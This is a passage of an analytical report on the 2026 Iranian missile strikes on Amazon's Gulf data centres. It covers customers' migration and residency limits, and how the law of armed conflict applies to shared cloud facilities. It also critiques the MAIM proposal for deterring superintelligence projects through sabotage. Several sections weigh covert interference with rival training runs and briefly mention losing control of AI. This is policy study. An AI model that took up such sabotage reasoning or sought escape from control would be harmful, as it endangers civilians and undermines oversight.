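In Bahrain, customers' ability to move their workloads depended heavily on timing. On 2 March AWS suggested that customers consider backing up their data outside the region if they could. Bahrain still had working zones then, and the second disruption was three weeks away. Customers who acted in that interval could move out, but after April it was too late. MongoDB, a database company with customers in both regions, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that workloads in Bahrain could not be migrated, backed up or restored. It urged customers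 in the UAE to move immediately rather than wait for repairs.

Some customers who lost data may have followed a standard recovery plan, keeping copies in two or more zones of one region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that the loss of two UAE zones at once defeated such plans, and that customers were responsible for their own remote backups. AWS said the damage in Bahrain also exceeded what services spread across several zones could withstand.

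Other customers were technically able to leave but not legally free to. In a notice preserved in a copy by Sentivel, AWS suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific, but told customers to consider their data-residency requirements, the rules on which country they must store data in. A UAE organisation that had to keep its data in the country couldn't move it without an exemption. According to industry insiders quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*, the UAE let some organisations move data abroad while Amazon worked on repairs. The newspaper doesn't name the organisations or say whether the government refused others. Unlike Ukraine, the UAE seems to have made its exceptions only after the first strike.

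Owners can therefore move ordinary cloud work elsewhere if they have a usable copy, permission to move it and machines to run it on. The restart time, R in the formula for training delays, was about one night for Careem, but had already reached 239 days for a customer still waiting for the original machines on 26 October. Careem needed only ordinary servers, which other AWS regions had available, so its quick move is weak evidence of how quickly a frontier training run could restart.

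### What changed by late 2026

The strikes didn't stop the construction of AI data centres in the Gulf. Analysts told EnterpriseAM that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued. In September Microsoft said it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion was new. It also planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November, and Amazon still planned to offer AI computing in Saudi Arabia.

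The US government made it easier to send accelerators to the region. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that a July 2026 rule lets G42 and its cloud company Core42 buy advanced American chips without an export licence until 6 April 2027. Eight American companies received the same exemption for their projects in the UAE.

Investors have nevertheless become more cautious. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, says the boards of several international developers are now warier of new commitments there. OpenAI, which the UAE had announced as the first tenant of the large AI campus, still hadn't signed a lease there in September, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Its report doesn't show that the war caused the delay. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, said in October that the first 200 megawatts would still be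 ready by the end of the year.

G42 and the Saudi company Humain have said they will strengthen their data centres against attack, without giving details. UAE officials have discussed building underground and placing air defences near computing sites. Either measure would raise the cost of facilities, which is already at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for servers and chips. Cheap and easy construction was one of the Gulf's main attractions, so expensive protection would make the region less attractive.

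The UAE is also considering replacing its planned five-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centres across the country, so that one attack would disrupt less of the work, according to a Reuters report summarised by EnterpriseAM. The largest training runs would then have to span several sites, which Meta's simulations suggest is practical with sites about 200 kilometres apart if the links are reliable. Officials have not settled the plan, and it isn't expected to affect Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase already under construction.

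## When the law of war permits an attack on a shared data centre

Iran said it attacked Amazon's data centres because they supported the US military. Two separate bodies of international law apply to that claim. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force against another state. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs what each side may attack once fighting has begun. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the Gulf strikes, points out that the law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A state that is lawfully defending itself can therefore still commit a war crime by bombing a building that the law protects.

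### Whether a state may use force at all

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

Destroying a rival's training run in peacetime doesn't easily fit either exception to the UN Charter's ban on force, which are self-defence and Security Council authorisation. Training a model isn't an armed attack, even if the developer's government hopes to use the model in a later war. The Security Council could in principle authorise action against a dangerous run, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can both veto it. A treaty limiting AI training probably couldn't authorise its parties to bomb violators, because Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over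 other agreements.

The prohibition on force also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be, which poses a legal problem for any policy of deterring training by threatening to destroy data centres. A cyber operation that briefly slows a training run probably doesn't amount to force, though it may break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

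A minority of lawyers and governments argue for a wider right of self-defence. They take the word "inherent" to preserve an older customary right, which allowed a state to use force before it was attacked. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments now accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen.

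The minority goes further, as the US government did in 2002 when it claimed a right to act against grave threats even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain. The best argument for this view is that some weapons leave no time to respond, so the last chance to stop an attack may come long before it. A state could make the same argument about AI if it believed that a rival's finished model would make defence impossible and that it could prevent this only during training.

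That argument depends on predicting that the model will work, that it will be militarily decisive and that the rival will use it to attack. Nobody can be confident of all three while a training run is under way. The closest precedent also counts against the argument. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which was intended to stop a future weapons programme.

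A state that struck anyway would also have to obey the targeting rules. According to Just Security, an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another, so those rules would apply from the first strike.

### The targeting rules

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it, but they are still bound by customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise finds the rules on the conduct of hostilities in both the Protocol and custom.

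| Rule | What it requires | Who accepts it as customary |
|---|---|---|
| Military objective, Article 52(2) | Attack only objects that contribute to military action and whose loss gives the attacker a definite advantage | Practically every state, including the United States |
| Doubt, Article 52(3) | Presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | Most, on the prevailing view, but they differ on how it works |
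| Proportionality, Article 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The ICRC and the United States, among many others |
| Precautions, Article 57 | Check the target and do what is feasible to limit civilian harm | The same, at least for the main duties |

An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". For a commercial data centre, the criteria that usually matter are its current "use" and its "purpose", meaning its intended future use.

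According to Just Security, the first part is fairly easy to satisfy. A data centre that processes military intelligence would pass, but one that holds only the personnel records of an army engineering corps's park rangers would not. A cloud company's contract with an army isn't enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. The second part is stricter. The ICRC's commentary on the treaty rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages" and requires those ordering an attack to have enough information to judge the advantage.

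Dinstein, a specialist in the law of war, calls the definition "very open ended" because an enemy could use almost any civilian object for military purposes. He finds that only the presumption in Article 52(3) softens it, but governments disagree about how strong that presumption is. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* collects their official positions. The Czech Republic expressly applies the presumption to cyber infrastructure. France applies it too, and rejects the weaker rule in the Tallinn Manual, an influential statement of the law by independent experts, which requires only a careful assessment. Germany requires a careful assessment first and applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain. Since 2023, the US military's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Before that, the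 manual's position was that customary law did not require any such presumption.

None of these governments specifies how much doubt is too much. Just Security says this depends on the value of the target, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. The treaty covers doubt about whether an object "is being used" for military action, so, read literally, it doesn't cover doubt about the object's future use.

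An attack on a confirmed military objective must still meet the rules on proportionality and precautions. The attacker must weigh the "concrete and direct" advantage it expects against the likely civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects. Under Article 57, it must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and give warning if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least. It must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

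### One military tenant among thousands

Armies use commercial clouds. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine's battlefield-management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud, and that AWS hosts the US military's Maven system. In a hypothetical data centre with 5,000 servers, an army at war runs targeting software on 100 of them, and thousands of civilian tenants use the rest.

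Under the dominant legal view, a data centre that the military partly uses can be a military objective in its entirety, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). The Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025) cites rulings that treated a bridge and a power station this way although civilians also used them. Costa Rica takes a narrower view of cyber infrastructure and would individually assess each computer, cable or router that an attacker can separate from the rest.

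Even governments that accept the dominant view disagree about the other 4,900 servers. On the view that Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel, damage to them doesn't count as civilian harm, because nobody could bomb the 100 without damaging the rest. The ICRC would count it, at least for servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. It would also require a more precise method if one were feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

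Both sides count civilians killed or injured in or near the building, and foreseeable deaths elsewhere, for instance if a hospital loses a critical system. But outsiders seldom know which services a data centre hosts, so an attacker may have found the army's servers without knowing that a hospital depends on the same building.

In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. They argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, so the attack may be indiscriminate even if those servers are a legitimate target. The argument is a good reason to worry about civilian harm, but it is hard to reconcile with the rulings on the bridge and the power station, since a bomb can't hit only the military traffic on a bridge either. Their objection seems stronger as an argument about proportionality, especially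 when the building supports water supplies or medical care.

The army that rents the servers must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and Moffet and Travers think this requires physically separate data centres. South Korea has a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon supplies the US military with self-contained modular ones. Just Security suggests that an army that can't separate its work could at least avoid buildings that host health or banking data. The duty depends on what is practicable, though, and Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it capabilities that government data centres can't. If the army fails in this duty, the attacker must still comply with its own obligations under the law of war.

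Experts writing about the Gulf strikes disagree less about these rules than about what they can conclude from the public facts. Moffet and Travers call Iran's attacks likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security gives no definitive verdict. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there is a serious case for attacking a data centre that materially supports military AI, but that this doesn't make these strikes lawful.

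Iran said it struck the Bahrain site to "identify" the site's role. If the translation is accurate, this statement weakens Iran's legal case, because the law required Iran to establish that role before attacking.

### A general-purpose model that an army may use later

The next case is a campus with one civilian tenant, which is training a general-purpose model. The country is at war, and its army may use the finished model. Nothing military runs on the campus yet, so an attacker would have to rely on the campus's "purpose".

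The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, gives the attacker its best argument. Alcala and Nasu argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure, such as oil refineries, as military objectives because of its design or latent military potential. Data centres important for AI may therefore qualify before any army uses them. A contract for military use can be enough evidence of the enemy's intent, and computers with exceptional processing power might qualify as an alternative source of computing for military simulations. The commander must still judge in good faith that the facility contributes to military action and that destroying it offers a definite advantage, since Alcala and Nasu don't presume that any of these places is a lawful target.

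Just Security sets a much higher standard, requiring future military use to be nearly certain. It also says that having trained a military model in the past doesn't make a data centre a target. Once the model is finished and running elsewhere, the data centre needs some other military role to qualify.

The stricter reading seems better for general-purpose models. Any large cluster of accelerators could do military work, so if that capability alone were enough, the largest AI sites in a country at war would all lose their protection, whatever their owners planned. Evidence of a specific military plan would change the answer. If an army had paid for the training run and was waiting to put the model into a weapons system, the campus would look much more like an arms factory, which is a military objective before its products reach the front.

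The attacker would still have to show a definite advantage, which may be difficult if the developer can finish the run elsewhere. In the earlier example, the run lost its facility two thirds of the way through, but the model was only twelve days late. That delay could matter in a short war if the army had nothing comparable. If it already had a slightly older model that was adequate, the advantage would be small, and it might be unclear whether the new model would perform any better. Such an advantage would be close to the indeterminate kind that the ICRC's commentary rules out.

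### A workload that has moved

In the third case, an attacker learns that an army's software is running in a shared data centre, but a scheduler may have moved it by the time of the attack. This is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because the data centre must meet the definition of a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time", that is, when the attack happens. If the data centre's only military use has ended and nobody intends to resume it, it is a civilian object again.

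Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each day that the workload leaves for good. The probability that it is still there after n days is

0.9ⁿ

which is 90% after one day, 48% after a week and 23% after two weeks. No rule sets a minimum probability. But after a week, an attacker with no newer information would probably be wrong about the building's present use, and it would have trouble claiming to have done everything feasible to verify the target.

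Under the law of war, a commander's decision is judged on the information reasonably available at the time, so a strike isn't automatically unlawful because the workload left an hour earlier. But an attacker that knows cloud workloads move can't simply rely on an old report. If it later learns that the workload has gone, it must call off the attack.

If the army has reserved machines in a shared data centre and returns to them every week, the building could remain a military objective between visits because of its purpose. The mere possibility that a scheduler will send military work there can't be enough, because the same is true of most data centres in the region.

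This problem is probably less serious for a frontier training run, which few facilities can host, than for the smaller workloads that an army is likely to run in a public cloud. These smaller workloads may also cross borders. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) warns that the computing behind a military operation may be spread over neutral states, so trying to stop it could widen the war. A belligerent that followed a workload into a neutral country and attacked it there would have to justify that use of force under the UN Charter. Russia would have had to do so if it had attacked the data centres elsewhere in Europe to which Ukraine moved its government's data.

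Even a workload that hasn't moved may have copies elsewhere, and commentators writing in 2026 disagree about how this affects the military advantage of an attack. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying one server may offer no definite advantage if the same information is stored in several places. UNIDIR says that the assessment of military advantage must ignore these copies. Just Security says that destroying one copy still offers a definite advantage, but a small one, which makes the harm to civilians harder to justify.

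UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the treaty, since a working copy elsewhere is surely one of the "circumstances ruling at the time". The position would be easier to apply, though, because attackers often can't know what copies exist. Just Security's approach only partly avoids that uncertainty, because an attacker must still estimate the advantage before comparing it with anything.

### Whether lost data and services count

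AWS acknowledged that it couldn't recover some customers' data, which was a serious loss for those customers. It is unclear whether Iran would have had to consider such a loss beforehand, because the proportionality rule covers "damage to civilian objects" and states disagree about whether data is an object.

Few states have taken a position on whether data is an object under the law of war. Biggio and Kastelic found 11 that had. Seven treat at least some data as an object, two do not, and two want further study. The Cyber Law Toolkit lists three states that do not treat data as an object (Chile, Denmark and Israel), so even the count is open to interpretation.

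The best argument for the restrictive view is that governments agreed to rules about objects, which they understood to be tangible things. On this view, governments can agree to protect data in the same way if they want to, and lawyers shouldn't do it for them by broadening the meaning of "object". Israel and Denmark add that their view doesn't leave data unprotected, because the targeting rules still apply to any deaths or physical damage that deleting data would foreseeably cause.

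Costa Rica gives perhaps the best answer. The law protected medical files, tax records and accounts when governments and companies kept them on paper, and it would be odd if they had lost that protection because someone scanned them. The ICRC similarly argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. The comparison with paper is persuasive for records that people need, but less so for replaceable data, such as one of several copies of a film. Too few states have stated a position for either view to be settled law.

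For a missile strike on a shared data centre, the dispute over whether data is an object adds to the one about civilian servers. Under the American and Israeli approach to dual-use buildings, an attacker might not have to count the tenants' servers. Under the ICRC's approach, it must count the servers, but whether it must also count the records on them depends on whether data is an object. If data is not an object, a server full of irreplaceable medical records might count no more than an empty one.

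There is even less agreement about interrupted services. Just Security says it is unsettled whether a loss of function without physical damage ever counts, though everyone agrees that mere inconvenience does not. On its reading, an attacker need not consider that people in Dubai can't reach their bank accounts unless this leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The text of the rule supports this, because it lists only death, injury and damage. War also interrupts so much ordinary business that counting every interruption might make the rule impossible to apply. The opposing argument is that modern societies run water supplies, hospitals and humanitarian aid through these services, so the most serious harm may come from the outage rather than the fire. Moffet and Travers point out that humanitarian agencies depend on the cloud to respond to a war.

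The same disagreement affects operations that damage no building. Suppose that, during a war, a state used a cyber operation to delete every checkpoint of a civilian training run without damaging any chips. Biggio and Kastelic's analysis of a similar case suggests that the legal result would depend on which interpretation applied. On the restrictive view, the deletion would not be an "attack" and would destroy no object, so proportionality and most of the precautions would not apply, although commanders would still have to take constant care to spare civilians. On the expansive view, it would be an attack on a civilian object and therefore unlawful, unless the data was itself a military objective.

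The expansive view might also require an attacker to delete data instead of bombing the building when both would give a similar military advantage, because deletion would be less dangerous to civilians. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that had discussed what counts as an attack in cyberspace. Twelve lean towards the expansive view, six lean towards the restrictive one, and six haven't committed themselves.

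## The argument for deterrence by sabotage, premise by premise

The best-known proposal for stability between AI powers relies on threats of sabotage, some of which the UN Charter would probably prohibit. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that one country will build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and then dominate the others or lose control of the AI. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they think the prospect of sabotage could deter governments from starting one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

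Their paper doesn't set the argument out as a list, but it needs six premises:

1. A rival's bid for AI dominance would be intolerable.
2. Other states can see the bid in time.
3. They can tell it from ordinary AI use.
4. They can disrupt it.
5. The rival believes that they would.
6. They can keep the conflict that follows from escalating out of control.

MAIM is partly a policy and partly a description. The authors recommend steps to make the standoff safer, but their abstract also says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers. Their executive summary says only that the world is approaching such a condition. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by proponents, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will become the default as governments recognize the possibility.

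The cautious version fits the evidence better. Mazarr, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China seems to expect a sudden, decisive defeat in AI. His colleague Jim Mitre did tell a US Senate committee in March 2025 that advanced AI might suddenly produce "a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Lawmakers have therefore heard the main fear behind MAIM, but Mitre was testifying as an outside expert, not stating government policy.

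### Would a bid for dominance be intolerable?

The authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become an enormous one.

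Critics doubt that the lead would be so decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could stay close by stealing finished models. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI couldn't reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

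Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that today's small gap is weak evidence of what would happen once research was automated. They add that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. That answer is enough to support the premise, because a state acts on what it fears. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

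### Seeing it in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, makes the fullest case against the premises about observation. A state can miss a real threat, such as a powerful new model design (a false negative), or see a threat that isn't there (a false positive). For example, the United States might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence.

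Arnold gives several reasons to expect both. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond. And a government has to watch many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some work at several sites.

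An example with invented numbers shows why a government can't easily avoid both mistakes. In the example, the government reviews the evidence on a rival once a month for five years, and each month's result is independent of the others. It can choose a sensitive alarm that has a 30% chance each month of detecting a real bid and a 1% chance of a false alarm when there is none, or a cautious one that lowers those chances to 10% and 0.1%.

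| Alarm | At least one false alarm in five years | Misses a bid lasting six months | Misses a bid lasting two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Cautious | 6% | 53% | 81% |

If two governments watch each other with the sensitive alarm, there is a 70% chance that at least one has a false alarm within five years. An alarm needn't lead to an attack, but a government that relies on MAIM has to be ready to act on its alarms.

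Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. That much time makes a missed bid much less likely. With the sensitive alarm, a government would miss a year-long bid only about 1% of the time. But the extra time doesn't reduce false alarms, which accumulate for as long as the standoff lasts.

Their other reply is that intelligence agencies can watch people and organisations as well as buildings. The original paper suggests following the professional activities of AI scientists, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. This is probably the best answer to shared and mobile computing. A developer can spread a training run over four regions, but the run still has one team, one body of code and one set of plans. Someone on that team would know which regions the run was using, even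 after it moved, and satellite images and power readings cannot provide that information.

But spying may work better for one side than the other. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. That matters because, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a sabotage standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to disrupt it. A rival can also feed a spy false information. And a government that discovers a foreign agent inside its leading AI company can't know whether the agent came to monitor a dangerous project or to steal it.

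### Telling it from ordinary use

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that only serves consumers. Because computing is shared, telling these projects apart is harder than detecting that a large project exists.

The recursion they most want to deter needn't look like a large training run. It could consist of many experiments and thousands of copies of a finished model doing research, which is inference. To use invented numbers, 10,000 copies that each needed eight accelerators would need 80,000 in total, as many as a very large training run, but only each group of eight would have to be close together. The developer could put 1,000 copies in each of ten regions, beside other copies of the same model that were answering customers. Many of the experiments could be modest jobs of the kind Meta's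 scheduler already moves between regions.

Size is therefore a weaker clue to a recursion than to a frontier pre-training run, which only a few sites can host. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. That is a good reply for pre-training, and it helps somewhat with a recursion, because a developer without tens of thousands of accelerators couldn't run one. But it only identifies the companies that could attempt a recursion, which would include all the leading developers.

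*Superintelligence Strategy* defines a recursion as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI helps people. The two differ in how much people still direct, but the chips do much the same work in both. Delaney calls the boundary fuzzy and continuous, and thinks a developer could approach it in small steps that never gave a rival an obvious moment to act. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article says that a recursion would probably take months and be discernible. If so, the evidence would probably come from staff who noticed they were no longer making the decisions.

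Even a government that was sure a recursion was under way would have to find where it was running before it could damage the right building. In the earlier example with 20 candidate sites, a site flagged by a fairly good sign of the run had only a 19% chance of being the right one. A strike on the wrong site could cut off banks and delivery companies, as the strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres did, and leave the project unharmed.

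The paper's proposed remedy is inspection. It argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they weren't hiding military preparations. It suggests that an AI system could in future examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Another problem is that the threat has to be believable before the inspectors arrive, when a state is least able to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

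Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They therefore propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This could help protect ordinary cloud services, but it would do less about a recursion, which might begin as a company's commercial research.

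### Disrupting it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined developer, who could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, repeating a critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, describe AI development as concentrated in a few huge and vulnerable places.

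These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different targets. The defenders of MAIM are right that a single pre-training run can be vulnerable, since it may depend on one campus. But stopping a country's whole AI effort would be a far larger undertaking, as the RAND critics say, because that effort includes every large cluster its companies own or rent, as well as their staff, code and saved models. Anthropic alone has contracts with at least eight suppliers of computing. MAIM is meant to stop the national effort, since its purpose is to prevent a rival's dominance.

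The delay needed depends on the size of the rival's lead. If the lead is six months, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated, a six-month delay would remove it. Delaney also uses six months as his test of whether sabotage has succeeded. None of the invented cases in the section on losing a facility produced a delay that long. If a checkpoint survived, losing a run's only site cut a six-month lead by half, and losing one of four equal sites cut it by about a ninth.

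But those cases assumed that one facility was lost and a substitute was available, and the largest clusters may not have a substitute. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. They give no support for that estimate, and such a blockade would hurt much of the industry, but a shortage of replacement accelerators would make every loss last longer.

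The original paper discusses at length whether a developer could bury its data centres. It estimates that underground construction would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars. This is a reasonable argument against burying the largest clusters. Spreading the work across several sites is more practical, but the paper treats less centralised AI development as a matter for "the far future". Google DeepMind and Microsoft have already made some progress towards it, although neither has publicly shown a frontier training run working across distant regions. The comment defending MAIM accepts that computing may become less concentrated, but suggests that states that value the standoff might agree to keep theirs in a few places.

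The authors would prefer covert interference and don't expect anyone to need to destroy a building. They compare this interference to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. This is a better answer to mobile computing, because an operation inside the developer's own organisation could affect a run wherever the scheduler had put it. Migration would then be a poor defence. Checkpoints would be a better one, because a developer that discovered the interference could return to a copy from before it began. Nobody knows how long the discovery would take, so this form of disruption is harder to assess from public evidence than the loss of a facility.

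### Believing the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a believable threat might not deter, because a state that gives up its AI project loses it just as surely as one whose project a rival sabotages, so the state might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence works by changing how a state judges its risks and doesn't require certainty.

A simple calculation shows what each side has right. Let W be the value to a state of winning the race, S the value of holding back and D the value of racing and being sabotaged. If p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing is worth (1 − p) × W + p × D on average. The state does better to hold back if

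p > (W − S) ÷ (W − D)

With invented values of 100 for W, 40 for S and 0 for D, the threat deters if the sabotage has more than a 60% chance of success. If D is 30, so that being sabotaged is nearly as good as holding back, the required chance rises to 86%. If D equals S, even certain sabotage gives the state no reason to hold back, which is the extreme case of the RAND objection.

So a deterrent doesn't have to be certain to work, but this one may have to be quite likely to work. The rival has to see the project, recognise what it is, be willing to act and succeed in disrupting it. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is too low in both examples. At 90% each, it is 66%, which is enough only in the first example. Multi-site training weakens the threat by making disruption less likely to succeed and by raising D, since an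 attack would do the developer less harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja would lower D by other means. A state that ignored warnings would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would give its rivals grounds for stronger measures. They also defend ambiguity about where the red lines are. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The example is fair, but everyone would recognise such an attack. It is less clear that ambiguity would restrain a developer whose ordinary work gradually became intolerable to a rival.

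The same American policy weakens the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American project, and it might prefer to risk American superintelligence rather than nuclear retaliation. Delaney also notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" and then doing little, so the United States might assume it was bluffing.

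It would also be hard to hide sabotage and use it as a warning in the same operation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who was responsible. Yet the original paper lists as an advantage that a training run's results are unpredictable enough to disguise interference. Large runs also often stop without any sabotage, and a developer that blames faulty hardware hasn't received the warning.

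*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. There is always a danger that one of them hasn't heard of it or isn't convinced.

### Containing escalation

The authors propose that states agree in advance on an escalation ladder, running from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. If both sides knew what each act meant, a cyberattack on an AI project would be less likely to look like the start of a war.

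Critics think the greater danger is fear of acting too late. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it expects the other to do so. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the consequences of a mistaken attack, and that an attack would reliably prevent it. Attacking then looks better than waiting whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds

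1 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

A government that reasoned this way could attack while believing it was probably mistaken, and would find it very hard to justify the attack under the law on self-defence. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports them, finding that the risk of escalation rises under both a race and a deterrence regime. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would be afraid anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage can add to the fears it is meant to manage, because it gives each side a reason to expect an attack and prepare for it. Agreed escalation ladders and regular talks could reduce the danger, and states could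 adopt both without threatening sabotage.

Shared data centres also create a risk that the two sides will disagree about how limited an attack was. The attacker might see the interruption of one AI project, while the victim might see an attack on its banks, government services and perhaps its army, all of which rented machines in the same place. Delaney similarly notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power.

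He also estimates how likely the whole sequence is. If China expects to be disempowered (70%), he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's judgments, and he doesn't claim they are more than that. But they show that someone can think each step of the argument probably holds and still expect MAIM to fail.

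### Building away from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack wouldn't endanger a city. Delaney lists the same measure among policies for supporters of MAIM, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

Siting a data centre far from where people live would reduce deaths and injuries nearby, but it wouldn't protect people elsewhere who depend on its services. The proposal therefore makes most sense for a campus that only trains models, and operators have good commercial reasons not to keep a campus that specialised. If governments required operators to separate training from ordinary cloud work, the two would also be easier to tell apart, which may be the more useful effect.

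Building data centres in remote areas also makes them more tempting targets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing valuable assets near civilians, because an attack on them would look more likely to escalate. By the same reasoning, threats to retaliate for an attack on a remote data centre are less believable. Someone who thinks sabotage is sometimes necessary may accept this risk, but a government that mainly wants to prevent attacks on its data centres has less reason to. Still, using a city's inhabitants as a deterrent would be a far worse policy than building in remote areas.

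### Whether to tell a rival what runs where

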